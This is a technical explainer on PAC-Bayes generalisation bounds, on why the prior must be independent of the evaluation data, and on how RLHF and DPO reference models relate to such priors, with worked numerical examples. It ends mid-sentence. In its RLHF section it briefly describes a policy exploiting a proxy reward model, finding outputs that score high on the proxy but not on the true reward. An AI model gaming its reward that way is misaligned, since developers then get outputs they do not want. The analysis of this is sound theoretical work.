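# Data-dependent priors in PAC-Bayes bounds, and reference models tuned on the same human feedback

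## PAC-Bayes bounds and training on human preferences: the background

A PAC-Bayes bound is a theorem of statistical learning theory that limits how far a model's measured performance on a given dataset can exceed its performance on new data from the same source. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", because the limit holds except with some small probability that the user picks in advance. The bound's tightness depends on the distance between the trained model and a starting point, called the prior, which the user must choose without the data that enter the bound. A prior chosen without knowledge of the data tends to be far from any good model, so the bounds are often too loose to be useful. Since the early 2000s, statisticians have looked for ways to use some of the data to choose the prior while keeping the guarantee.

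Developers of language models train a model on human judgements of which of two responses is better, and penalise it for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is the same divergence that measures distance from the prior in a PAC-Bayes bound. But developers have often already tuned the reference model on human judgements, sometimes the same ones that produced the reward signal whose influence the penalty should limit.

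### Loss and risk

Suppose raters have made 20,000 comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses to it, and a rater's choice between them. A predictor here is any model that scores a response, given its prompt. Its loss on a comparison is 1 if it scores the rejected response above the chosen one, and 0 otherwise.

The true risk of a predictor is its expected loss on a new comparison drawn from the same mix of prompts, response-writing models and raters. We can't compute the true risk, but we can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the m = 20,000 comparisons that make up the evaluation data.

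The empirical risk is a good estimate of the true risk if the predictor was fixed before the raters started work. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) starts from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities. The inequality implies that the true risk exceeds the empirical risk by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) with probability at most δ, where m is the number of comparisons. For δ = 0.05 and m = 20,000, this margin is below 0.009.

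The estimate becomes less reliable once someone uses the comparisons to choose the predictor, because some candidates will score well by luck and picking the top scorer favours them. With M candidates, one can apply Hoeffding's inequality to each at a failure probability of δ/M and add the failure probabilities, a step known as the union bound. The margin becomes √(ln(M/δ)/(2m)). In the example, a hundred candidates raise the margin only to 0.014. Alquier attributes the ln M term to the need to learn which of the M predictors is best.

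For neural networks, the union bound's penalty for the number of candidates is enormous. Alquier gives the example of a small network that classifies images of 100 by 100 pixels and whose weights can only be +1 or −1. It has about a million weights, so there are about 2 to the power of a million candidates, and with 10,000 training images the upper bound on the error rate is several times larger than 100%. Such a bound is vacuous, because we know without any data that the error rate can't exceed 100%. With real-valued weights, the number of candidates M is infinite and the union bound gives no guarantee.

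### Prior, posterior and Maurer's bound

PAC-Bayes bounds weight the candidate predictors instead of counting them. The prior, P, is a probability distribution over predictors. It must be independent of the evaluation data, because the proof treats P as a constant while the data vary. The posterior, Q, is another distribution over predictors, and it may depend on the data in any way.

The terms "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics and are a little misleading here. As van Erven (2014) points out in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*, the prior need not reflect prior beliefs, and the results hold for any way of choosing the posterior Q, not only Bayes' rule. The only requirement is that one can sample from Q. A system that draws a predictor from Q whenever it needs one is a randomized predictor, and its risk is the average risk of the predictors it draws. For a neural network, one usually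 samples from Q by adding Gaussian noise to the trained weights.

The distance between the two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected log-ratio of Q to P under Q:

KL(Q||P) = E_{h∼Q}[ln(Q(h)/P(h))].

The KL divergence, KL(Q||P), is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when Q = P and infinite when Q puts probability where P puts none. Q therefore needs noise when the prior is continuous, because such a prior gives any single weight setting probability zero, and the KL divergence would be infinite without noise. If P spreads its probability evenly over M predictors and Q picks one of them, the KL divergence is ln M, the same term that appears in the union bound. If P is a Gaussian centred on weights w₀ with standard deviation σ in every direction, and Q is a Gaussian of the same width centred on w, then KL(Q||P) = ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²).

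Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, proved the version of the bound on which much later work builds. Suppose that the m evaluation examples are independent draws from one distribution, that m is at least 8, and that losses lie between 0 and 1. Write L̂(Q) for the empirical risk of the randomized predictor and L(Q) for its true risk. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, every posterior Q satisfies

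kl(L̂(Q) || L(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q||P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m.

The kl in small letters is the KL divergence between two biased coins, kl(q||p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). To get a limit on the true risk, one puts the empirical risk in for q and searches for the largest p that still satisfies the inequality. A cruder form needs no search. Pinsker's inequality, kl(q||p) ≥ 2(p − q)², turns the bound into

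L(Q) − L̂(Q) ≤ √((KL(Q||P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)).

Dziugaite and Roy (2018) note in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* that this convenience comes with a much looser bound, especially when the empirical risk is close to zero.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the inequality holds for every posterior Q at once. A developer may therefore do a hundred training runs on the 20,000 comparisons and keep whichever gives the lowest limit, without correcting δ. Each run's limit already includes a penalty for that run, its KL term. The developer cannot choose the prior P by comparing results on the same sample in this way.

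In the running example, with δ = 0.05, the term ln(2√m/δ) is about 8.6 nats. Suppose, for illustration, that KL(Q||P) is 2,000 nats and that the developer fixed P before the comparisons were collected. The gap between true and empirical risk is then at most √(2,008.6/40,000), or about 0.22. If a model misorders 25% of the 20,000 comparisons, the bound on its true error rate is 47%, barely better than chance. If it misorders none, the simplified bound is 22% and Maurer's full version is under 10%.

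Nearly all of the 0.22 comes from the KL term. Setting Q = P would shrink the gap to 0.015, but if the prior was chosen without the comparisons, the posterior would have learned nothing from them and would probably get about half of them wrong. Dziugaite and Roy note that posteriors with low empirical risk often bear little resemblance to a prior that ignores the data, which makes the KL term large. In the Gaussian picture, 2,000 nats means that training moved the weights by about 63σ. Centring the prior half as far from the trained weights would cut the KL to 500 nats and the gap to about 0.11, so the choice of centre can matter as much as the amount of data.

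The logarithmic term, by contrast, hardly matters here, although it was the subject of Maurer's note. His bound has ln(2√m) where earlier versions had ln(2m), and it divides by m instead of m − 1. He notes that for 10,000 examples, this lowers the failure probability for the same numerical limit from 1 in 100 to below 1 in 10,000. He also showed that the inequality behind the √m has the right order in m, so removing the term, if anyone can, would take a completely different proof.

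PAC-Bayes bounds go back to *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997). Shawe-Taylor's later slides, *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, describe that result as a bound on the error in terms of the volume of a sphere that fits inside the version space, the set of predictors that agree with all the data. *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1999) gave guarantees for any prior on any set of concepts. McAllester wanted people to be able to encode their expectations in a prior and still have a guarantee if those expectations were wrong, provided the data are independent draws. Langford and Seeger found the kl form of the bound for losses of 0 or 1 in 2001, and Maurer extended it to any loss between 0 and 1 in a note that had circulated since 2004.

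For a long time nobody could get informative bounds from PAC-Bayes theorems for deep networks. Alquier dates the change to 2017, when Dziugaite and Roy obtained upper bounds between 0.16 and 0.22 on the error rate of networks that classify handwritten digits. The actual error rate was about 0.03, so the bounds were still at least five times too high.

### Training on human preferences

A language model fresh from pretraining continues text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers commonly fix this in stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses to sample prompts, called demonstrations, and developers continue training the model on them. The resulting model often serves as the reference model, π_ref, in later stages.

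The developers then sample two or more responses to each of many prompts and ask raters which is better. The answers are the preference data, and the 20,000 comparisons of the running example are of this kind. From them the developers fit a reward model, a network that gives a score r̂(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. The usual assumption is that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Here σ is the logistic function and no longer a standard deviation. Training minimises the average of

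−ln σ(r̂(x, chosen) − r̂(x, rejected)).

This loss is larger than ln 2 whenever the reward model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. The average training loss divided by ln 2 is therefore an upper bound on the empirical risk defined above, and a developer who reduces the training loss also lowers that bound.

In the last stage the developers train the language model itself, now called the policy and written π, to produce responses that score well. For each prompt the objective is

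E_{y∼π}[r̂(x, y)] − β·KL(π(·|x) || π_ref(·|x)),

averaged over prompts. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The penalty is there because r̂ is only a proxy. It stands for a true reward r*, what the developers actually want from a response, and it rests on comparisons between responses that earlier models happened to write. Far from those responses r̂ is an extrapolation, and a policy that maximises it without restraint tends to find outputs where r̂ is high and r* is not. The coefficient β sets how much reward the policy must gain for each nat of divergence.

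This objective has an exact solution. A lemma in Alquier's tutorial, which he credits to Kullback for finite sets and to Donsker and Varadhan in general, covers any expression of the form E_π[h] − KL(π||π_ref) with h bounded. Its maximum is at π_ref reweighted by e^h. With h = r̂/β, for each prompt,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes one line: the objective equals β ln Z(x) − β·KL(π||π*), and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π*. Distributions of this form are Gibbs distributions, and 1/β is the inverse temperature. The same lemma gives the best posterior for a fixed prior in one family of PAC-Bayes bounds, which is the formal reason for comparing π_ref with a prior.

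The value of β strongly affects π*. Suppose there are two possible responses, and π_ref assigns 10% probability to the better one and 90% to the worse one. If the reward model scores them 1 and 0, the better response has a probability of 23% under π* with β = 1 and 86% with β = 0.25. If its probability under π_ref were zero, it would also be zero under π* for every β. Training only approximates π*, since the optimiser is imperfect and the network cannot represent every distribution.

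Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model. One solves the formula for π* for the reward, which gives

r̂(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x),

and then substitutes the policy's own log-ratio for the reward in the rater model. The two responses in a comparison share a prompt, so the terms in Z(x) cancel, and the loss on a comparison becomes

−ln σ(β ln(π(chosen|x)/π_ref(chosen|x)) − β ln(π(rejected|x)/π_ref(rejected|x))).

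A developer can minimise this directly on the comparisons, without sampling from the policy or using reinforcement learning. *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao's (2026) monograph on the theory of deep learning, presents DPO straight after RLHF, as a consequence of the KL-penalised solution.

Both methods yield a predictor for the running example. After RLHF, the natural one is the reward model r̂. After DPO, it is the score β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and a loss of 1 means that training multiplied the reference model's probability of the rejected response by a larger factor than its probability of the chosen one. The reference model is therefore both part of the predictor evaluated on the 20,000 comparisons and the distribution from which the penalty measures divergence.

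## Why the prior must not depend on the evaluation data

Maurer's bound holds for any prior that the developer fixes without using the evaluation data. If the developer uses that data to choose the prior, the bound can fail with probability close to 1 instead of at most δ.

### One million random scoring rules

Suppose a developer has 100 comparisons and a list of one million scoring rules, each of which chooses between the two responses in a comparison by an independent coin flip. Every rule has a true accuracy of 50%. The number of comparisons a given rule orders correctly has mean 50 and standard deviation 5, and the chance of 73 or more is about 1 in 430,000. Among a million rules, two or three should reach 73 by luck, so the best rule typically scores about 73%.

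The developer keeps the best rule, so the posterior Q puts all its probability on it. Suppose the developer also chooses the prior P after seeing the scores, and puts all of P on the same rule. Then KL(Q||P) = 0. With m = 100 and δ = 0.05, ln(2√m/δ) is 6.0 nats, and the simplified bound limits the gap between true and empirical risk to √(6.0/200), or 0.17. The rule's true accuracy should therefore be at least 56%, and Maurer's full version gives the same figure, but the true accuracy is 50%.

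With δ = 0.05, the bound should fail at most 5% of the time, but here it would fail practically every time the developer repeated the exercise with fresh comparisons. The claimed accuracy exceeds 50% whenever the best rule gets at least 68 comparisons right, and on average about 200 of the million rules do.

With a uniform prior over the million rules, KL(Q||P) is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. The gap can then be as large as √(19.8/200), or 0.31, and the bound guarantees an accuracy of only 42%. This guarantee is valid but uninformative, since a coin flip gets 50%. The 13.8 nats account for the search over a million rules, and a prior on the winning rule avoids them only because the developer chose that prior after the search.

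### The step of the proof that fails

The proof of a PAC-Bayes bound in an appendix to *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms* (Maurer, 2024) is convenient here because it leaves the step that needs independence until last.

Write S for the evaluation data. For each predictor h, let

f(S, h) = m·kl(L̂(h) || L(h)),

where L̂(h) is the empirical risk of h on S and L(h) is its true risk. This quantity is large when the sample gives a misleading picture of h. The proof has to limit its average under Q.

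**Change of measure.** For any dataset and any two distributions P and Q,

E_{h∼Q}[f(S, h)] ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln E_{h∼P}[e^{f(S, h)}].

This inequality follows from the lemma that gave the optimal policy in the previous section. We can also prove it directly by rewriting the average over P as an average over Q of e^f times P(h)/Q(h), then applying Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The left side involves Q, which the developer chose after seeing the data, but on the right Q appears only in the KL term. P need not be independent of S in this step, because S is fixed.

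**Markov's inequality.** The average E_{h∼P}[e^{f(S, h)}] is a positive number that depends on the data. Markov's inequality states that a positive random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, every Q satisfies

E_{h∼Q}[f(S, h)] ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln ξ + ln(1/δ), where ξ = E_S E_{h∼P}[e^{f(S, h)}].

The number ξ is called the exponential moment. The proof applies Markov's inequality to a quantity that does not contain Q, so a single failure event covers all posteriors. A developer can therefore do a hundred training runs and keep the one with the lowest bound. At this point in the proof, P could still depend on the data.

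**Exchange of the averages.** The inequality is useless until someone puts a number on ξ. If the developer fixed P without the data, the two averages can change places:

ξ = E_{h∼P} E_S[e^{f(S, h)}].

The inner average now concerns one fixed predictor and a random sample, the case covered by Hoeffding's inequality and its relatives. In his 2004 note on the PAC-Bayesian theorem, Maurer proved that this inner average is at most 2√m for every h, provided m is at least 8, so its average over P is also at most 2√m. Since kl is convex, kl(L̂(Q) || L(Q)) is at most the average of kl(L̂(h) || L(h)) under Q, and dividing by m gives the bound of the previous section.

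If the prior depends on the data, write it P_S. Its weights now change along with e^f, and the averages cannot change places. For a countable set of predictors, one can say exactly what goes wrong:

ξ = Σ_h E_S[P_S(h)]·E_S[e^{f(S, h)}] + Σ_h Cov_S(P_S(h), e^{f(S, h)}).

The first sum is at most 2√m because the averaged weights E_S[P_S(h)] form a valid fixed prior. The second sum comes from the prior's dependence on the sample, and it is positive when the prior tends to give a predictor more weight on samples that misrepresent its risk.

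In the example of the million rules, a rule with a true accuracy of 50% that gets 73 out of 100 comparisons right has an e^f of about 59,000. Averaging over samples, including the rare ones on which the best rule does even better, gives a ξ of between four and five million, whereas a fixed prior would have kept ξ to at most 20.

### Bounds with a data-dependent prior

One can stop the proof before the exchange and still have a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

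E_{h∼Q}[f(S, h)] ≤ KL(Q||P_S) + ln ξ + ln(1/δ), where ξ = E_S E_{h∼P_S}[e^{f(S, h)}].

The result comes from Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*. They state it for one fixed rule that turns datasets into posteriors, and Maurer restates it for all posteriors at once. It holds for any function f for which ξ is finite. The paper points out that PAC-Bayes theorems usually assume a prior chosen without the data, a bounded loss and independent examples, and that all three assumptions serve only to bound ξ. The prior can therefore depend on the data if ξ is bounded by some other argument, but the bound on ξ may add as much as the data-dependent prior takes off the KL term.

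With a million rules, a developer who puts the prior on the winner gets the same guaranteed accuracy as with the uniform prior, 42%. The KL term is zero, but the bound on ln ξ is 13.8 nats higher than for a fixed prior. This is because, for any sample, e^f for the winning rule is no larger than the sum of e^f over all million rules. Averaging over samples gives ξ ≤ 1,000,000 × 2√m, and ln 1,000,000 is about 13.8.

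In other cases ξ stays small even though the prior depends on the whole sample. Rivasplata and colleagues consider a Gibbs prior, which reweights a base distribution by e^{−γL̂(h)} and so favours predictors that did well on the evaluation data, more strongly for larger γ. For losses between 0 and 1, they choose f = √m(L(h) − L̂(h)) and show that

ln ξ ≤ 2(1 + 2γ/√m) + ln(1 + √e).

The argument relies on no single example having much influence on the prior, which holds because changing one of the m examples changes the exponent by at most γ/m.

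In the running example, with 20,000 comparisons, δ = 0.05 and a posterior equal to this prior, the KL term is zero. The bound on the gap is then 0.06 for γ = 100 and 0.24 for γ = 1,000, and it is vacuous for γ = 10,000. Maurer's tighter analysis of the same distribution bounds the gap by γ/m + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), which gives 0.014, 0.059 and 0.51 for the same three values of γ.

As γ grows without limit, the Gibbs prior concentrates on the predictor with the lowest empirical risk, which is what the developer with the million rules did by hand. So the prior's use of the data can go gradually from harmless to fatal. Maurer thinks his method is unlikely to handle γ above m without very strong and unnatural assumptions.

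### What a prior may depend on

Dziugaite and Roy point out that the prior must be independent of the sample but may depend on the distribution that the data come from. A prior that favoured predictors with low true risk would therefore be valid, but nobody knows the true risks.

The prior may depend on data other than the evaluation data. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) states the requirement as independence from the sample used to compute the empirical risk. Suppose the developer trains a prior on last year's comparisons and evaluates on this year's. Given last year's comparisons, the prior is fixed, so the proof holds and the bound fails with probability at most δ. Since this is true whatever last year's comparisons were, it is true overall. The posterior can use both years' comparisons. But this year's comparisons must be independent draws even given last year's, which is an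 assumption about how the developer collected them.

A prior chosen from a list that the developer fixed in advance is also valid if the bound accounts for the choice. With K candidate priors, the union bound adds ln K to the KL term, and the developer may then compute the bound for every candidate on the evaluation data and report the best. Alquier describes a version with unequal weights, in which candidate j has probability p(j) and choosing it adds ln(1/p(j)) instead of ln K. A candidate with probability 1/2 then adds about 0.7 nats.

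This usually loosens the bound only slightly. In the running example, where KL(Q||P) was 2,000 nats, a choice among a thousand candidates adds 6.9 nats and raises the bound on the gap by less than 0.001. A developer who doesn't know how wide to make a Gaussian prior should therefore list many widths beforehand and use the data to choose among them. The spacing of the candidates matters a little. Alquier calculates this for λ, a tuning constant in some PAC-Bayes bounds, where trying every whole number up to m adds ln m and trying only powers of e adds about ln ln m. For m = 20,000 these are 9.9 and 2.3 nats.

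The million rules fit this description too. The developer had fixed the list in advance, so adding 13.8 nats to the bound's complexity term to account for the choice would have made the prior on the winning rule valid.

Unless the bound includes a correction, the prior must not depend on the noise in the evaluation sample, meaning whatever is peculiar to these 20,000 comparisons and would be different in another 20,000. The obvious violation is to centre the prior on weights trained on the same comparisons. The KL term then almost disappears, and a model that misorders 25% of the comparisons appears to have a true error rate of at most 26.5%. The true error rate may happen to be below that figure, but the calculation doesn't guarantee it. A model that had memorised every comparison would get an equally small gap between its observed error rate and the bound.

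A developer can easily violate this requirement in less obvious ways. They might try several reference models, pick the one with the best bound on the comparisons, and forget to count the rejected ones in K. Or the candidates might be checkpoints from a training run on the same comparisons. The list of candidates then did not exist before the data arrived, so the ln K term does not cover the choice.

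A prior chosen using the sample often reflects some of the sample's noise as well as the distribution. Dziugaite and Roy suggest that if no individual example has much effect on the prior, the prior should behave as if it depended only on the distribution. They make this precise with differential privacy, and their proof uses max-information, which measures how far the prior is from being independent of the sample.

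### The oracle prior and mutual information

Since a prior may depend on the distribution, it makes sense to ask which prior would be best for someone who knew the distribution completely. The answer depends on how the developer gets from data to posterior, so fix a learning rule that turns each dataset S into a posterior Q(S). Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, use a form of the bound in which the KL term appears outside any square root:

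L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q)/b + (KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2b(1 − b)m),

for a constant b between 0 and 1 that one fixes in advance. Here the prior affects the average value of the bound only through the average KL, so the best prior on average is the one that minimises E_S[KL(Q(S)||P)].

That prior is P* = E_S[Q(S)], the average of the posteriors that the learning rule would produce over all possible datasets. Dziugaite and colleagues call it the oracle prior and credit the idea of optimising the prior in this way to a 2003 paper by Langford and Blum. To see why it is best, split ln(Q/P) into ln(Q/P*) + ln(P*/P) and average over datasets and over draws from Q(S). Drawing a dataset and then a predictor from Q(S) is the same as drawing a predictor from P*, so the second part becomes a KL divergence:

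E_S[KL(Q(S)||P)] = E_S[KL(Q(S)||P*)] + KL(P*||P).

The last term is never negative, and it is zero when P = P*, which leaves the mutual information between the data and the predictor, I(S; h). The mutual information of two random quantities is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Here it measures how much, on average, the choice of predictor depends on the dataset drawn. It is zero when the learning rule produces the same posterior from every dataset.

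So no prior chosen without the evaluation data can have an average KL below I(S; h), however much the developer knows about the distribution. In the example of the million rules, even complete knowledge of the distribution doesn't help. All the rules are equally good and equally likely to be selected, so the oracle prior is the uniform prior. Apart from a small correction for ties, the mutual information is 13.8 nats.

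For language models the picture is more hopeful, because much of what training does to the weights would be the same for any sample of comparisons from the same source. Suppose each posterior is a Gaussian of width σ around the trained weights w(S), and consider only priors that are Gaussians of the same width. The best centre is the average of w(S) over datasets. With any other centre w₀, the average KL is

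(‖E_S[w(S)] − w₀‖² + V) / (2σ²),

where V is the average squared distance of w(S) from its own mean. The first part is a shift that every dataset would have produced, and knowing the distribution removes it. The second part is variation from one dataset to another. If three quarters of the squared distance in the running example were common shift, the oracle centre would bring the average KL down from 2,000 to 500 nats. The proportion is invented, and for a real model one could estimate them only by repeating the training on several fresh sets of comparisons.

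Mutual information also limits the average gap directly. Alquier proves a version of the PAC-Bayes bound that holds on average over datasets instead of with high probability. With the oracle prior and the best value of λ, it gives

E_S[L(Q(S)) − L̂(Q(S))] ≤ √(I(S; h)/(2m)).

For the million rules, the right side is at most 0.26. The actual average gap is about 0.24, since the winner gets nearly 74 comparisons right on average and has a true accuracy of 50%. So in this example, nearly all of the 13.8 nats correspond to real overfitting rather than to a loose proof.

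One can also optimise the prior and the posterior in turn. For a given prior, the posterior that minimises the bound is a Gibbs distribution, and for a given posterior rule, the best prior is the average posterior. Van Erven notes that each step lowers the bound, and asks whether the alternation converges to a stable prior and whether that prior is unique.

In practice, nobody can compute the oracle prior, because it is an average over datasets that nobody has collected. Catoni's localized prior approximates it with a Gibbs distribution based on the true risk, and other methods estimate it from part of the data. Dziugaite and colleagues found that a prior estimated from part of the data can do better than the oracle prior, provided that the empirical risk excludes that part.

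## In what sense a reference model is a PAC-Bayes prior

RLHF and PAC-Bayes bounds both penalise KL divergence from a starting distribution. But a PAC-Bayes prior is a distribution over hypotheses, and a language model is a distribution over responses, so whether π_ref is a prior depends on what counts as a hypothesis. If each response is a hypothesis, π_ref itself is the prior. If each setting of the model's weights is a hypothesis, the prior is a distribution over weights, perhaps centred on those of the reference model. A third view starts from the fact that π_ref wrote the responses that people judged. Researchers who study learning from the logs of a deployed system take this view, and call the model that wrote the logs the logging policy.

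| Hypothesis | Prior | Evaluation data | What the prior must be independent of |
|---|---|---|---|
| A response to a given prompt | π_ref | The comparisons behind r̂ | The noise in those comparisons, and so the random errors of r̂ |
| A setting of the weights | A distribution over weights | Prompts, and scored responses that the trained model writes to them | Those prompts and responses |
| A rule that assigns a response to every prompt | A distribution over rules, built from the logging policy | Logged prompts, responses and rewards | The logged data, which come after the logging policy |

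### Responses as hypotheses

In a bandit problem, a learner picks one action at a time and sees only that action's reward. Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems*, consider the case where the hypotheses are the actions, so a distribution over hypotheses is a policy. If the prior is the policy that collected the data, the posterior with the best guaranteed reward is the one that maximises estimated reward minus KL/λ, for a constant λ fixed in advance. They point out that Proximal Policy Optimization, a common algorithm for the last stage of RLHF, is based on the same principle. For a language model, the actions are the possible responses to a prompt x, the prior is π_ref(·|x) and the posterior is π(·|x).

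The change of measure from the previous section holds for any function and any two distributions. Taking λ(r̂ − r*) as the function, for some λ > 0, and dividing by λ gives

E_π[r̂ − r*] ≤ (KL(π||π_ref) + ln E_{π_ref}[exp(λ(r̂ − r*))]) / λ.

The left side is how much the proxy reward overstates the true reward on the trained policy's responses. The logarithm on the right, the log-moment, depends only on the proxy's errors on the reference model's responses.

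Setting λ = 1/β and rearranging gives

E_π[r*] ≥ E_π[r̂] − β·KL(π||π_ref) − β ln E_{π_ref}[exp((r̂ − r*)/β)].

The first two terms on the right are the RLHF objective, and the last does not contain π. So RLHF maximises a lower bound on the true reward, whatever errors r̂ has. But the developer doesn't know the bound's value, because the last term depends on r*.

As a rough example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the errors of r̂ on the reference model's responses are approximately normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The log-moment is then 0.005λ², and with the best λ the inequality limits the overstatement to 0.14·√KL, which is 0.14 at a divergence of 1 nat and 0.45 at 10 nats. The KL is for a whole response, not a single token.

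The inequality cannot be improved without more information about the errors. Flynn and colleagues state when the change of measure becomes an equality. Here, equality holds for the policy proportional to π_ref·exp(λ(r̂ − r*)), which moves probability towards the responses that the reward model overrates most.

The inequality involves no sampling or failure probability, so it always holds, even if the developer tuned π_ref on the same comparisons that produced r̂. Independence matters when someone has to estimate or assume a value for the log-moment.

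To estimate the log-moment, a developer could sample responses from π_ref and have careful experts score them as a stand-in for r*. The sample should exclude responses the reward model was trained on, because its errors there are probably smaller than elsewhere. Even a fresh sample can miss rare errors. Suppose r̂ is exact except on one bad response, which it overrates by 1 and which π_ref gives with probability one in a million. A sample of 10,000 responses will miss it 99% of the time, and the estimated log-moment will then be zero. A policy that always gives this response has a KL of 13.8 nats, so with λ = 20 the estimate would limit the overstatement to 0.69, although the actual overstatement is 1. The true log-moment at λ = 20 is 6.2 nats, which gives the correct limit of 1.0.

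The alternative is to assume something about how r̂ varies with the comparisons. Suppose the developer fixed π_ref before the raters started work, and regard the comparisons, and therefore r̂, as random. Markov's inequality and the exchange of averages then work as they did for predictors. With probability at least 1 − δ over the comparisons, every policy satisfies

E_π[r̂ − r*] ≤ (KL(π||π_ref) + ln ξ + ln(1/δ)) / λ, where ξ = E_{y∼π_ref} E_comparisons[exp(λ(r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y)))].

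The inner average is now over random reward models, with the response fixed. If the error on each response is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 over repeated collections of comparisons, ln ξ is again 0.005λ². With δ = 0.05 and λ chosen in advance for a divergence of 10 nats, the limit is 0.51 instead of 0.45. If the developer tuned π_ref on the same comparisons, we cannot swap the two averages. The next section covers the consequences.

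This assumption is much stronger than the ones behind Maurer's bound. In that bound, the empirical risk of a fixed predictor is an average of m independent losses, so its error has mean zero and shrinks as m grows. The score r̂(x, y) is instead the output of a neural network that may not have been trained on any comparison involving y. If raters tend to prefer longer answers regardless of quality, r̂ will overrate long answers in every repetition. Fixing π_ref in advance protects against the noise in the comparisons but not against a bias that every set of comparisons would share.

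### Weights as hypotheses

In most PAC-Bayes work on neural networks, a hypothesis is a setting of the weights. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, apply this approach to RLHF. In their setting, a developer evaluates a trained policy on n prompts by sampling K responses, called rollouts, to each. Each rollout contributes its proxy reward r̂ minus β times the log-ratio ln(π/π_ref), with the log-ratio clipped to [−τ, τ]. Tang and colleagues study how far the average of these contributions can be from the true objective, which uses the true reward r* and an unclipped log-ratio.

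Their Theorem 2 holds for any prior P over weights that is independent of the evaluation prompts and rollouts. With rewards between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all posteriors Q at once. The difference is at most the sum of three errors:

- a sampling error, (1 + 2βτ)(1 + 1/√K)·√((KL(Q||P) + ln(8/δ))/(2n));
- a reward-shift error, E_{θ∼Q}[C(θ)]·√L, where L is the mean squared error of r̂ on the distribution from which its training data came;
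- a clipping error, β times the average amount by which clipping changes the log-ratio.

KL(Q||P) appears only in the sampling error. For instance, with 20,000 prompts, four rollouts each, β = 0.1, τ = 5, δ = 0.05 and a KL(Q||P) of 2,000 nats, the sampling error is 0.67, compared with 0.03 if Q = P. Picking one of M checkpoints from a list fixed in advance adds only the usual ln M.

The reward-shift error does not shrink with more prompts or rollouts. The factor C(θ) is √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy's prompts and responses from those in the reward model's training data. Tang and colleagues assume that π_ref, or a mixture of models they also call π_ref, produced those training responses. If the policy's prompts and the training prompts also come from the same distribution, C(θ) is the square root of the average of (π/π_ref)² under π_ref.

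C(θ) is much more sensitive to rare responses than the KL divergence is, because it squares the ratio. If a policy raises the probability of the bad response from one in a million under π_ref to 1%, its KL from π_ref is only 0.08 nats, but its C(θ) is 10. In general, C(θ) is at least e^{KL/2}, where KL is the divergence between response distributions, averaged over prompts. At 10 nats, C(θ) is at least 148, so the reward-shift error is below 1 only if the root-mean-square error of r̂ on its training distribution is below 0.007. Under the normal assumption above, the response-level inequality gave a limit of 0.45 at this divergence, even with an error of 0.1. The chi-squared version is looser because it covers every error pattern with the same mean square, however concentrated the errors are.

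In this theorem, the reference model and the prior P are separate objects. The reference model defines the log-ratio in the penalty and the distribution behind the reward model's training data. A developer may centre P on the reference model's weights as long as the evaluation prompts and rollouts are fresh, even if the developer tuned π_ref on the preference data that also trained r̂. But L measures error against r*, which, as Tang and colleagues point out, one usually can't observe from comparisons. Reusing preference data therefore leaves the sampling term intact but can make any estimate of L misleading.

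### Bounds for verifiable rewards

The RLHF bound is hard to turn into a useful number because its KL terms are in the thousands and L is unobservable. Researchers have obtained useful numbers for tasks where a program can check the answer, for example by running unit tests. For these tasks the bound uses the true reward, so the reward-shift error disappears.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, treat the changes that training makes to a fixed base model's weights as hypotheses. Their prior gives higher probability to changes with shorter descriptions, roughly 2^{−b} for a change that takes b bits to describe. The KL term for a single change is then about b·ln 2.

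They first had to deal with the randomness of the responses. A PAC-Bayes proof compares all hypotheses on the same sample, but here each model writes its own responses. Zhu and colleagues use a standard trick: add random noise from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution) to the model's score for each possible next token, and pick the token with the highest total. With suitable scaling, this gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The response is then a deterministic function of the prompt, the noise and the weights, and neither the prompt nor the noise depends on the weights. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than the average reward on m training prompts with n responses each, minus

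(1 + 1/√n)·√((b ln 2 + 2 ln b + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)).

A change that compresses to 5,000 bits would loosen the bound by about 7 percentage points with 456,285 prompts, the size of their mathematics dataset, and 64 responses per prompt. With only 20,000 prompts, it would loosen the bound by 33 points.

To get descriptions this short, they trained a model in three steps:

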